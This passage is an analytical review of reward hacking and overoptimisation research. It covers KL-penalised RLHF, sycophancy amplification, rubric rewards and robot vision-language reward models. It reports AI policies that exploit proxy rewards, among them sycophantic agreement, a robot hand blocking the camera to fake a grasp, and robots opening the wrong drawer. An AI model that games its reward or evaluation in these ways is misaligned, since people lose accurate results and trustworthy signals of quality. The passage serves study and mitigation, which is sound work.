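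H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With an error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1 (the most a policy can earn in one step), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A designer can use this relationship to work out how bad a reversal can be, which is more useful than knowing only that one exists.

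### Low test error, high regret

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its error on data not used in training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., ICML 2025) shows that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that optimisation produces. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model achieves that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. This can happen because the error is averaged over the outputs in the data, and optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces.

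A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the data, and its average error is 0.002. But a policy that maximises the proxy reward will give the bad answer every time, so its regret is 1, the maximum here.

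An average error below 0.001 would rule this out, because the reward model could not then overrate the bad answer enough to score it above the good one. But this threshold depends on how rare the bad answer is, so no single level of test error is low enough for every dataset. If the bad answer made up one in a million answers in the data, the error would have to be below one in a million.

Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist under regularised training, including training with the KL penalty used in RLHF. The exponential tilt shows why. Suppose the initial policy produces answers in the proportions shown in the table, with an average true reward of 0.75. With β = 0.5, the trained policy gives the good answer 72% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time, and the average true reward rises to 0.86. With β = 0.1, it gives the bad answer 98% of the time, and the average true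 reward falls to 0.02.

So a strong enough penalty works for this reward model, but a larger error on the bad answer can outweigh the same penalty without raising the average error much. At β = 0.5, a proxy reward of 5.4 for the bad answer would bring its share to about 90%, with an average error of 0.0054. If the bad answer started at one in a million, it would need a proxy reward of 8.8 to reach the same share, and the average error would be below 0.00001. The proxy reward it needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to its starting probability.

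This calculation relies on the reward model giving extreme scores. If the developers cap its scores between 0 and 2, training at β = 0.5 can multiply the odds of the bad answer against any other answer by at most about 55. The cap gives little protection if the bad answer starts with a probability of one in a hundred, but enough if it starts at one in a million. The worst case therefore depends on the range of the scores as well as on the average error and the penalty.

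*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies the same gap for methods that sample answers and select among them. It proves that low regret also requires coverage, meaning that the initial policy must be sufficiently likely to produce high-quality answers. A reward model's test score does not measure coverage, because the score does not depend on the policy that developers later optimise.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

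The boldest version of the structural explanation comes from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", and claim that it follows from five axioms whatever the training method:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and fluency.
2. The evaluation reduces these to a smaller number of dimensions.
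3. Optimisation is effective, meaning that the policy's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The policy has limited effort to divide between the dimensions.
5. When a policy uses several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The argument comes from principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how an employer (the principal) can pay a worker (the agent) when some of the work is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that such workers shift effort towards tasks that are easier to measure. Wang and Huang treat the designer as the principal and the policy as the agent.

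In their model, dimension i has a true weight w_i, and the evaluation rewards it with weight r_i if it covers that dimension at all. The policy divides its effort as if the weights were

- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w_i for a dimension that it ignores

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's aims, drives the policy's behaviour. A dimension's distortion index is its effective weight divided by its true weight. The index is lowest, at 1 − λ, for dimensions that the evaluation ignores. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension, so the policy puts less effort into these dimensions than the designer would want, and the true reward falls short of its maximum.

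Suppose the evaluation covers fluency but not accuracy, all weights are 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The λ = 0 row is a baseline that the theorem excludes.

| λ | Index for fluency | Index for accuracy | Effort on accuracy | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 23% |

The reward is the same in every row, and only its influence on the policy changes. If the evaluation also covered accuracy, with a weight of 1, the loss would be zero in every row. The loss therefore requires both a gap in the reward and a policy that responds to it. Wang and Huang defend the third axiom by saying that denying it means denying that alignment training can work at all. That is fair, but a theorem that assumes effective optimisation cannot show that reward design alone causes hacking.

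A more serious problem is that the axioms do not imply the conclusion. Wahi's objection to the Proxy Compression Hypothesis applies here too. The correctly weighted sum of all the quality dimensions is a single number, as the second axiom allows, yet a policy that maximises it divides its effort ideally. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the evaluation covers some dimensions and completely ignores others, and it derives the harm from that assumption.

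The distortion index can also give wrong predictions. According to Wang and Huang, a dimension that the evaluation covers receives too little effort whenever its index is below 1. In the example above with λ = 0.5, reducing the reward's weight on fluency to 0.8 lowers fluency's index to 0.9. Yet fluency still gets 76% of the effort, far more than the ideal 50%, because the policy shifts effort to it from accuracy. Whether a dimension receives too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

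The fifth axiom supports a separate claim, that hacking gets worse as developers give a policy more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If every tool and every pair adds one quality dimension, ten tools produce 55 dimensions and a hundred produce 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Evaluation could plausibly fall behind in this way, but the count gives every dimension equal weight, and most pairs of tools may hardly matter.

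Wang and Huang tested none of this. They point out that flattery and padded answers fit their model, but both behaviours were well known before they built it. They leave controlled experiments to future work, including an obvious one that gives the same AI model more tools and measures quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores.

### Will training find the error?

Skalse's definition counts any reversal between two policies as hackability, however small the reversal and however unlikely training is to produce it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* starts from the same kind of definition, then considers the size of the error.

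The cleaning robot example shows that a proxy can be hackable by definition yet harmless even under the strongest optimisation. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen, while the true reward is 1 for each. If the robot can randomise, this proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic 10 percentage points less often and the kitchen 10.05 points more often lowers the proxy reward and raises the true reward, by about 0.0005 each. But the policy that maximises the proxy reward cleans all three rooms, which also maximises the true reward. Training that makes the robot more likely to clean each room raises both rewards at every step.

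A proxy can rank every individual output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Always producing the middle output earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Choosing the best or the worst output with equal probability earns 1.5 on average by both measures, so the proxy ranks this policy higher even though its true reward is lower. Best-of-n would still choose the best output in its sample, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) confirms that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for this method. The same paper proves that such a model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly identical scores to the outputs that the initial policy produces.

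The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases where the proxy underrates excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training for clean dishes is very unlikely to produce such behaviour, and it would not be a problem if it did.

Other definitions compare fewer policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call Skalse's definition "particularly strict" and apply it to only two policies, the trained one and a reference policy. They prove that once their repair method settles on a policy, the repaired reward is unhackable on this pair. The proof assumes noise-free preferences over every pair of behaviours that the two policies can produce, which no real dataset contains. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' weaker definition,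 in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking likewise occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the policy worse than a reference policy.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study when training itself produces a reversal, which these definitions leave open. They assume that the verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer, sometimes accepts wrong answers but never rejects correct ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q).

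Suppose that at the start of training, the verifier accepts 40% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 36% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60%, of which 30% are wrong. The policy now exploits the verifier far more often, but 42% of its answers are correct, so the true reward has risen. If half of the accepted answers were wrong instead, only 30% would be correct, and this would be a reversal in Skalse's sense. Moya and colleagues prove that, in an idealised training process without random noise, a reversal occurs exactly when at some moment

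p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall. In the paper's experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward did rise while correctness fell.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" that still allows the true reward to improve steadily as optimisation gets stronger.

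Still, developers can't assume that the model won't encounter the errors during training. Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can't tell from the record of a training run (the prompts, answers and verifier's decisions) whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct. To find out, developers need separate evidence about the true reward, such as human audits of some accepted answers.

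Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than their theorem allows. The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow from it, as the example of the robot whose reward for the kitchen is slightly too low shows. They advise restricting the set of possible policies, limiting optimisation, or looking for methods that do not optimise a reward at all. None of these measures repairs the reward, even though their theorem is the strongest formal support for blaming reward hacking on flawed rewards.

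## Which errors does optimisation amplify?

A reward model may overrate many kinds of bad output, but training makes only some of them more common. When training uses a KL penalty, a developer can work out which ones from how often the initial policy produces each kind of output and how the reward model scores it.

A hypothetical policy succeeds at a task 20% of the time. Another 15% of its outputs are plausible failures, which look right but aren't, and the remaining 65% are obvious failures. The reward model scores successes 0.64, plausible failures 0.61 and obvious failures 0.20. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic for a reward model to score obvious failures far below successes and plausible failures almost as high as successes.

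### Deriving the exponential tilt

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. Write p for an output's initial probability, p′ for its probability after training and r for its score. Moving a tiny amount of probability from output B to output A changes the objective in proportion to

[r_A − β log(p′_A / p_A)] − [r_B − β log(p′_B / p_B)]

At the optimum no such move can help, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value C for every output. Solving for the new probability gives

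p′ = p × exp((r − C)/β)

This is the exponential tilt, and C takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the share of successes by exp(1.28), or 3.60, the share of plausible failures by 3.39 and the share of obvious failures by 1.49. The products are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.97, which sum to 2.20. Dividing each by that sum gives about 33% successes, 23% plausible failures and 44% obvious failures. Plausible failures become more common even though the reward model ranks every success above every failure.

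### Outcomes grow while they score above the average

The optimum shifts as β falls, so it is convenient to measure pressure by 1/β. Differentiating the logarithm of an outcome's share with respect to 1/β gives a simple result:

growth rate of an outcome's share = its mean score − the policy's current average score

In the example, the initial policy's average score is 0.35. Plausible failures score 0.61, so they become more common at first, as do successes. Under weak optimisation pressure, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean proxy reward exceeds the average of the outcomes it competes with.

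Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. They use an equivalent comparison, between the mean score of agreeing answers and the mean score of the other answers to the same prompt. The restriction to one prompt matters because an answer can only take probability from other answers to that prompt, so how it scores against the average for easier questions makes no difference. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit them with the condition, extend it to any set of outcomes that a policy trades against one another, and test it on robots.

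Training moves probability towards high scores, which raises the average score, so an outcome's share can grow at first and shrink later. The table shows this for three rewards, with shares rounded to whole percentages.

| Scores (success, plausible, obvious) | β | Success | Plausible failure | Obvious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | – | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.64, 0.61, 0.20 | 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 44% |
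| 0.64, 0.61, 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.64, 0.61, 0.20 | 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.5 | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.18 | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% | 85% | 0% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 65% | 7% | 29% |

With the original scores, plausible failures peak at about 35% near β = 0.12, where the policy's average score reaches 0.61. As β falls further, they score below average and successes increasingly replace them, so that by β = 0.01 they are down to about 4%. More optimisation would eventually fix this problem, but only because the reward model still scores successes slightly higher.

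If plausible failures score 0.70 and successes 0.60, the start of training looks much the same. Successes rise to 30% at β = 0.5 because they still score far above the average. They peak at about 38%, then fall to 15% at β = 0.05 and towards zero as β falls further. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their gold scores.

A faithful reward gives successes 1 and both kinds of failure 0. With this reward and β = 0.5, plausible failures fall to about 7%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the wider gap between the scores also moves the policy further. When β is raised to match the original reward's KL divergence of 0.09, plausible failures still fall, to about 12%, and successes rise to 39%. The reward determines which failures can grow, but how much they grow and whether the growth later reverses depend on the optimisation pressure.

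### Why the top scores take over

Real outcomes do not all get one fixed score. Some plausible failures will look much better to the reward model than others, and strong optimisation favours these disproportionately. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in any behaviour's share:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the behaviour's initial share, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over the other outputs, and Z is the average over all outputs. For plausible failures in the original example at β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.15 × 0.85 × (3.39 − 1.99)/2.20, or about 8 percentage points.

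When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing mean scores. When β is small, the exponential makes a few very high scores outweigh the rest. Shapira and colleagues show that this can reverse the direction of change. In a numerical version of their example, half of the initial answers agree with the user, and each scores 1. The other half correct the user. One correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.3. Agreement rises from 50% to 55% at β = 2 but falls to 15% at β = 0.5, where the few corrections that score 3 outweigh all the other answers.

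The reversal is welcome in this case, but it would be harmful if sycophantic answers had the rare top scores. A developer who compares only mean scores would correctly predict the direction of the effect under weak optimisation but could get it wrong under strong optimisation.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the tilt has little effect on a behaviour that the initial policy almost never or almost always shows, unless the scores differ enough to compensate. A model that almost always gives the same answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes, therefore has little sycophancy to amplify. The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. As Luo and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can also create behaviour that reweighting the initial outputs does not predict.

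Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but the factor n·u^(n−1) replaces the exponential, where u is an output's rank by proxy reward. The size of the gap between two scores therefore makes no difference. In the original example, plausible failures rise from 15% to 24% with three draws and fall to 9% with ten. The tilt needed a very small β to separate scores of 0.64 and 0.61, but best-of-n favours the higher score as strongly as if the gap were large, even when the proxy has ranked the worse output higher.

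### Sycophancy as a test of the rule

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models.

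On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. The researchers then ran best-of-n on answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had the higher mean and decreased where correction did, so the measured scores predicted the direction of change. Because the reward models stayed fixed, these changes came from selection rather than from a change in the reward.

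The 30 to 40% figure is less reliable than the direction test because the researchers gave the generating model different instructions to get clearly agreeing and clearly correcting answers. The two groups may therefore also differ in tone or length, which the study did not control for, and the reward models may be responding partly to those differences.

The paper also traces the error back to the raters. With unlimited data and a Bradley–Terry model that fits the raters exactly, the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers agreement, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of that preference. The gap is therefore a structural error that more data would not remove.

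How often raters choose agreement does not determine whether optimisation makes it more common, though. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction with probability 0.7, except that one agreeing answer in five is so fawning that the probability drops to 0.02. Raters still choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.10 because log-odds give heavy weight to near-certain defeats. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement less common.

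Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep such answers from becoming more common than in the initial policy. When m₁ exceeds m₀, the penalty that does this while changing the trained policy least is β × log(m₁/m₀). For plausible failures in the original example, with β = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.27. Plausible failures then stay at 15%, and successes rise to 36% instead of 33%.

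Shapira and colleagues' correction requires somebody to supply a detector for the unwanted behaviour. If a developer could reliably recognise plausible failures, the reward model would not have scored them 0.61. Detecting agreement with a known false belief is probably easier than detecting failure in general, but Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit an imperfect detector too. They prove that their correction is minimal and leave tests of its practical benefit to later work.

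### How much do errors among the best answers matter?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask what happens when a reward model ranks some part of the quality range wrongly. They express true quality as a percentile among the initial policy's answers, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is a function f of true quality and has the same even spread. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, however wrong the proxy's ranking is. The average true quality after training is

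∫ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Here u is a proxy score and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive it. This is also the chance that an answer from the trained policy beats one from the initial policy. At β = 0.1, the answers with the highest proxy score get about 22,000 times the weight of those with the lowest, so mistakes at the top of the scale count for far more.

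Their "top c% wrong" case reverses the ranking within the best c% of answers and leaves the rest correct. The "worst c% wrong" case reverses the ranking within the worst c%. The formula gives these win rates against the initial policy:

| β | KL | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 66% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 60% |
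| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 98% | 92% | 52% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half has almost no effect on the win rate once optimisation is strong. When the top half is reversed, the win rate rises from 50% to about 63% near β = 0.2, then falls back towards 50% as optimisation strengthens. Even a proxy that ranks only the best tenth correctly and reverses everything below it reaches a 97% win rate at β = 0.02.

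Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region. The theorem supports this if "high-reward" means a high proxy reward, but the effect can look milder in their two cases. When a reversal stays within the best c% of answers, the win rate under unlimited optimisation pressure falls to 100% minus c%. Reversing the top tenth therefore cannot bring it below 90%, because even the worst answer in that tenth beats 90% of the initial policy's answers.

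The more dangerous error is giving a terrible answer a top score. If the proxy swaps the best 1% of answers with the worst 1% and ranks everything else correctly, the win rate falls from 81% at β = 0.1 to 59% at β = 0.02 and about 14% at β = 0.005. Misjudging the worst answers is safe only if the proxy still ranks them near the bottom.

### Better rubrics for strong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make rewards more accurate among strong answers. They used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked which criteria an answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two answers and asked it for criteria that distinguished them.

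For example, two strong answers to a medical prompt about a patient with serious symptoms tied. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of them did.

The researchers compared pairs of "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with pairs of "great" answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the most elaborate version, they repeated the refinement on the highest-scoring answers from a wider set of strong models. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 judged the results against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from the stronger and the weaker Qwen model.

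| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
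| Refined on four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The agreement figures count ties as errors, so a value below 50% does not mean that the rubric did worse than a coin toss.

In the cleanest comparison, refining the rubrics with one good pair improved agreement more on weaker answers, while refining them with one great pair improved it more on stronger answers. The great pair led to higher win rates in all three domains, as the theorem suggests. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the diverse rubrics took much longer to decline.

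In the table, diverse pairs produced higher win rates than four ordinary great pairs, despite slightly lower agreement on stronger answers. Accuracy among strong answers therefore may not fully explain the win rates. Diverse pairs also did better on weaker answers, and they may have covered more kinds of mistake.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, much like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the win rates cannot reveal criteria that GPT-4.1 misses. HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-curated rubrics, provides some independent support for the health results. The score there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the diverse ones.

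### Rewarded features that have nothing to do with quality

A more basic limit is that the theorem treats the proxy as a function of true quality alone, so two equally good answers must receive the same score. A reward model biased towards long answers breaks this assumption. So does the one described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The running example also breaks it if only success matters, because the plausible and obvious failures are then equally bad but score 0.61 and 0.20.

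*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* fills this gap with its split of the learned reward into true quality q and a spurious feature s, r = αq + (1 − α)s. Under the exponential tilt, answers of quality q have their total probability multiplied by

exp(αq/β) × average of exp((1 − α)s/β) among answers of quality q

and then rescaled. The first factor always favours better answers. The second depends on how the spurious feature varies among answers of each quality.

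If s is independent of q in the initial policy, the second factor is the same at every level of quality and cancels out. Quality then still improves, but more slowly, as it does with independent noise. A spurious feature lowers quality only when its association with bad answers is strong enough to outweigh the first factor.

Checking that the feature is uncorrelated with quality isn't enough to rule this out. Suppose half of the initial answers have quality 0.6 and always have s = 0.5. The other half have quality 0.4, with s = 0 or s = 1 equally often. Average s is the same in both groups, so s is uncorrelated with quality. With α = 0.5, the worse answers' share falls from 50% to 48% at β = 0.5, but rises to 91% at β = 0.05. It rises because stronger optimisation favours the answers with s = 1, which are all in the worse group.

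The paper's own example has three outputs and α = 0.6.

| Output | Initial share | Quality q | Spurious feature s | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality are positively correlated among the initial policy's outputs, because almost all of them are good or fair and the reward ranks those two correctly. Average quality starts at 0.74. Moderate optimisation raises it to about 0.86 near β = 0.035, mostly by replacing fair outputs with good ones. The hack scores only 0.02 more than the good output, so only very strong optimisation separates them. But once β falls below about 0.008, average quality is worse than at the start, and it approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero.

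### Why ranking accuracy is a poor guide

Developers often judge a reward model by the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In the rare-hack example, this share is about 92% for pairs of different outputs drawn from the initial policy. Like the low average errors that Fluri and colleagues studied, this figure is reassuring only while the hack stays rare.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. The original reward (0.64, 0.61 and 0.20) and the faithful one (1, 0 and 0) both rank every success above every failure. But at β = 0.5, optimising the original reward raises the share of plausible failures to 23%, while optimising the faithful one cuts it to 7%.

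A less accurate reward model can produce a better policy. Suppose the correct order is success, plausible failure, obvious failure. Scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20 rank 88% of pairs with different outcomes correctly, since the only mistake is to place plausible failures above successes. Rearranging these scores as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.60 lowers accuracy to 62%, because every obvious failure now ranks above every plausible one. At β = 0.05, however, the policy succeeds 15% of the time with the more accurate reward and 69% of the time with the less accurate one. The less accurate reward does better because it still scores successes highest and confuses only the two kinds of failure.

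Experiments also suggest that a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts behaviour after optimisation only imperfectly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. How accuracy was measured also affected how well it predicted performance. Luo and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that accuracy is an imperfect predictor.

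## How do robots exploit learned visual rewards?

A reward model that judges a robot from video, like the people who label its training data, can use only what the camera shows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots with a reward learned from human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. *Learning from human preferences*, an OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray about this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen.

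The human evaluators mistook this for grasping, so their labels were wrong and the reward model's error was structural. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which changed what the evaluators could see but not the strength of the optimisation.

### How a vision-language model scores a robot

Newer robot reward models are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text together. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each receives an instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, and outputs one score for the whole attempt:

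1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change.
3. There is good progress, but the result violates a major requirement or several requirements.
4. One minor requirement is missing.
5. The final state meets every requirement.

They chose a five-point scale after experiments on simulated tasks. Policies trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no judgement of success, and a five-level progress score worked about as well as a continuous one.

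Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues made examples of failure from successful ones in two ways. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short without changing the instruction. Adding some real robot attempts scored by people brought the training set to about 45,000 examples.

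*Robometer* (2026) introduced a similar general-purpose reward model of the same name, which learns partly from comparisons between robot attempts. One of its outputs is the probability that the robot has succeeded, which developers can use directly as a reward.

### Closed drawers and hovering toys

Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos with human-verified scores. Their 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 points on a five-point scale. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, had an average error of 0.91.

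These averages can hide how badly Gemini misjudged individual videos. In one, the robot was supposed to pull a drawer open but missed the handle, and Gemini gave it 5 out of 5 even though the drawer stayed shut. In another, the robot did open the drawer, and Gemini gave it 2. In a third, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel, and Gemini gave it 5 although the video ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel.

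The researchers also asked Gemini to describe the videos. Its descriptions got the objects and the general movement right, but the one for the closed drawer had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling the box, and the one for the monkey had the robot placing the toy on the towel. Both descriptions included the usual ending of such a task, which the video did not show.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on both tasks with three different reward sources. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

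| Reward source | Toy on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The reward matters here, because the training method was the same in every case. But the results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from reward hacking. A policy that gets 2 out of 5 for opening the drawer may have failed to learn the task, rather than learned to earn reward without opening the drawer.

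### Rising reward without any success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of hacking. They used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to decide whether a simulated robot had completed a task. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg, but the model often classified the task as complete as soon as the robot had picked it up. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

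The tasks were learnable with an accurate reward. With true rewards, policies on this benchmark peaked at around 60 to 80% success.

Before policy training starts, their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the reward model. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong judgements and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one only if it does better on a few demonstrations. The new instructions describe visible details, such as the shape of the nut or exactly where a mug has to end up. Some are wrong, such as one that describes a blue stick as red, but still produce more accurate rewards.

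On a task where the robot moves a can, the model given the original instruction rewarded 26.1% of video clips in which the task was unfinished and recognised every success. With the new instruction, it rewarded no unfinished clips but recognised only 68.8% of successes.

Missing some successes to avoid rewarding failures is usually a good trade when training a policy. If the model misses successes at random and never rewards a failure, a policy that always succeeds still earns the highest average reward. But if the model reliably rewards some kind of failure, that failure earns as much as success, and the policy may well find it first because it's easier.

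The search puts nearly all its weight on avoiding false positives. It maximises the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects plus 0.01 times the share of successes that it recognises. The original instruction for the can task scores 0.749 and the new one scores 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, although no policy could learn from it. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeat the search several times from different starting points.

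The false positive rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in the simulated tasks it was measured on three successful demonstrations cut off at different points. These clips contain no dropped cans or other real failures. The better performance of policies trained with the new instructions is stronger evidence. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original, and roughly equal to the rate from training with a manually defined success test.

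### Opening the wrong drawer

If true success stays at zero, anyone who measures it will notice. In *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues studied a failure that is easier to miss because true success rises at the same time.

Their first task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if it missed that threshold and the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels came from drawer positions recorded in the simulator, which the reward models never received.

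Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which generates a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run with Robometer's success probability as the reward. In control runs, they instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, with the same initial policy, optimiser and amount of training.

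The table shows the average changes over 512 test attempts per policy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

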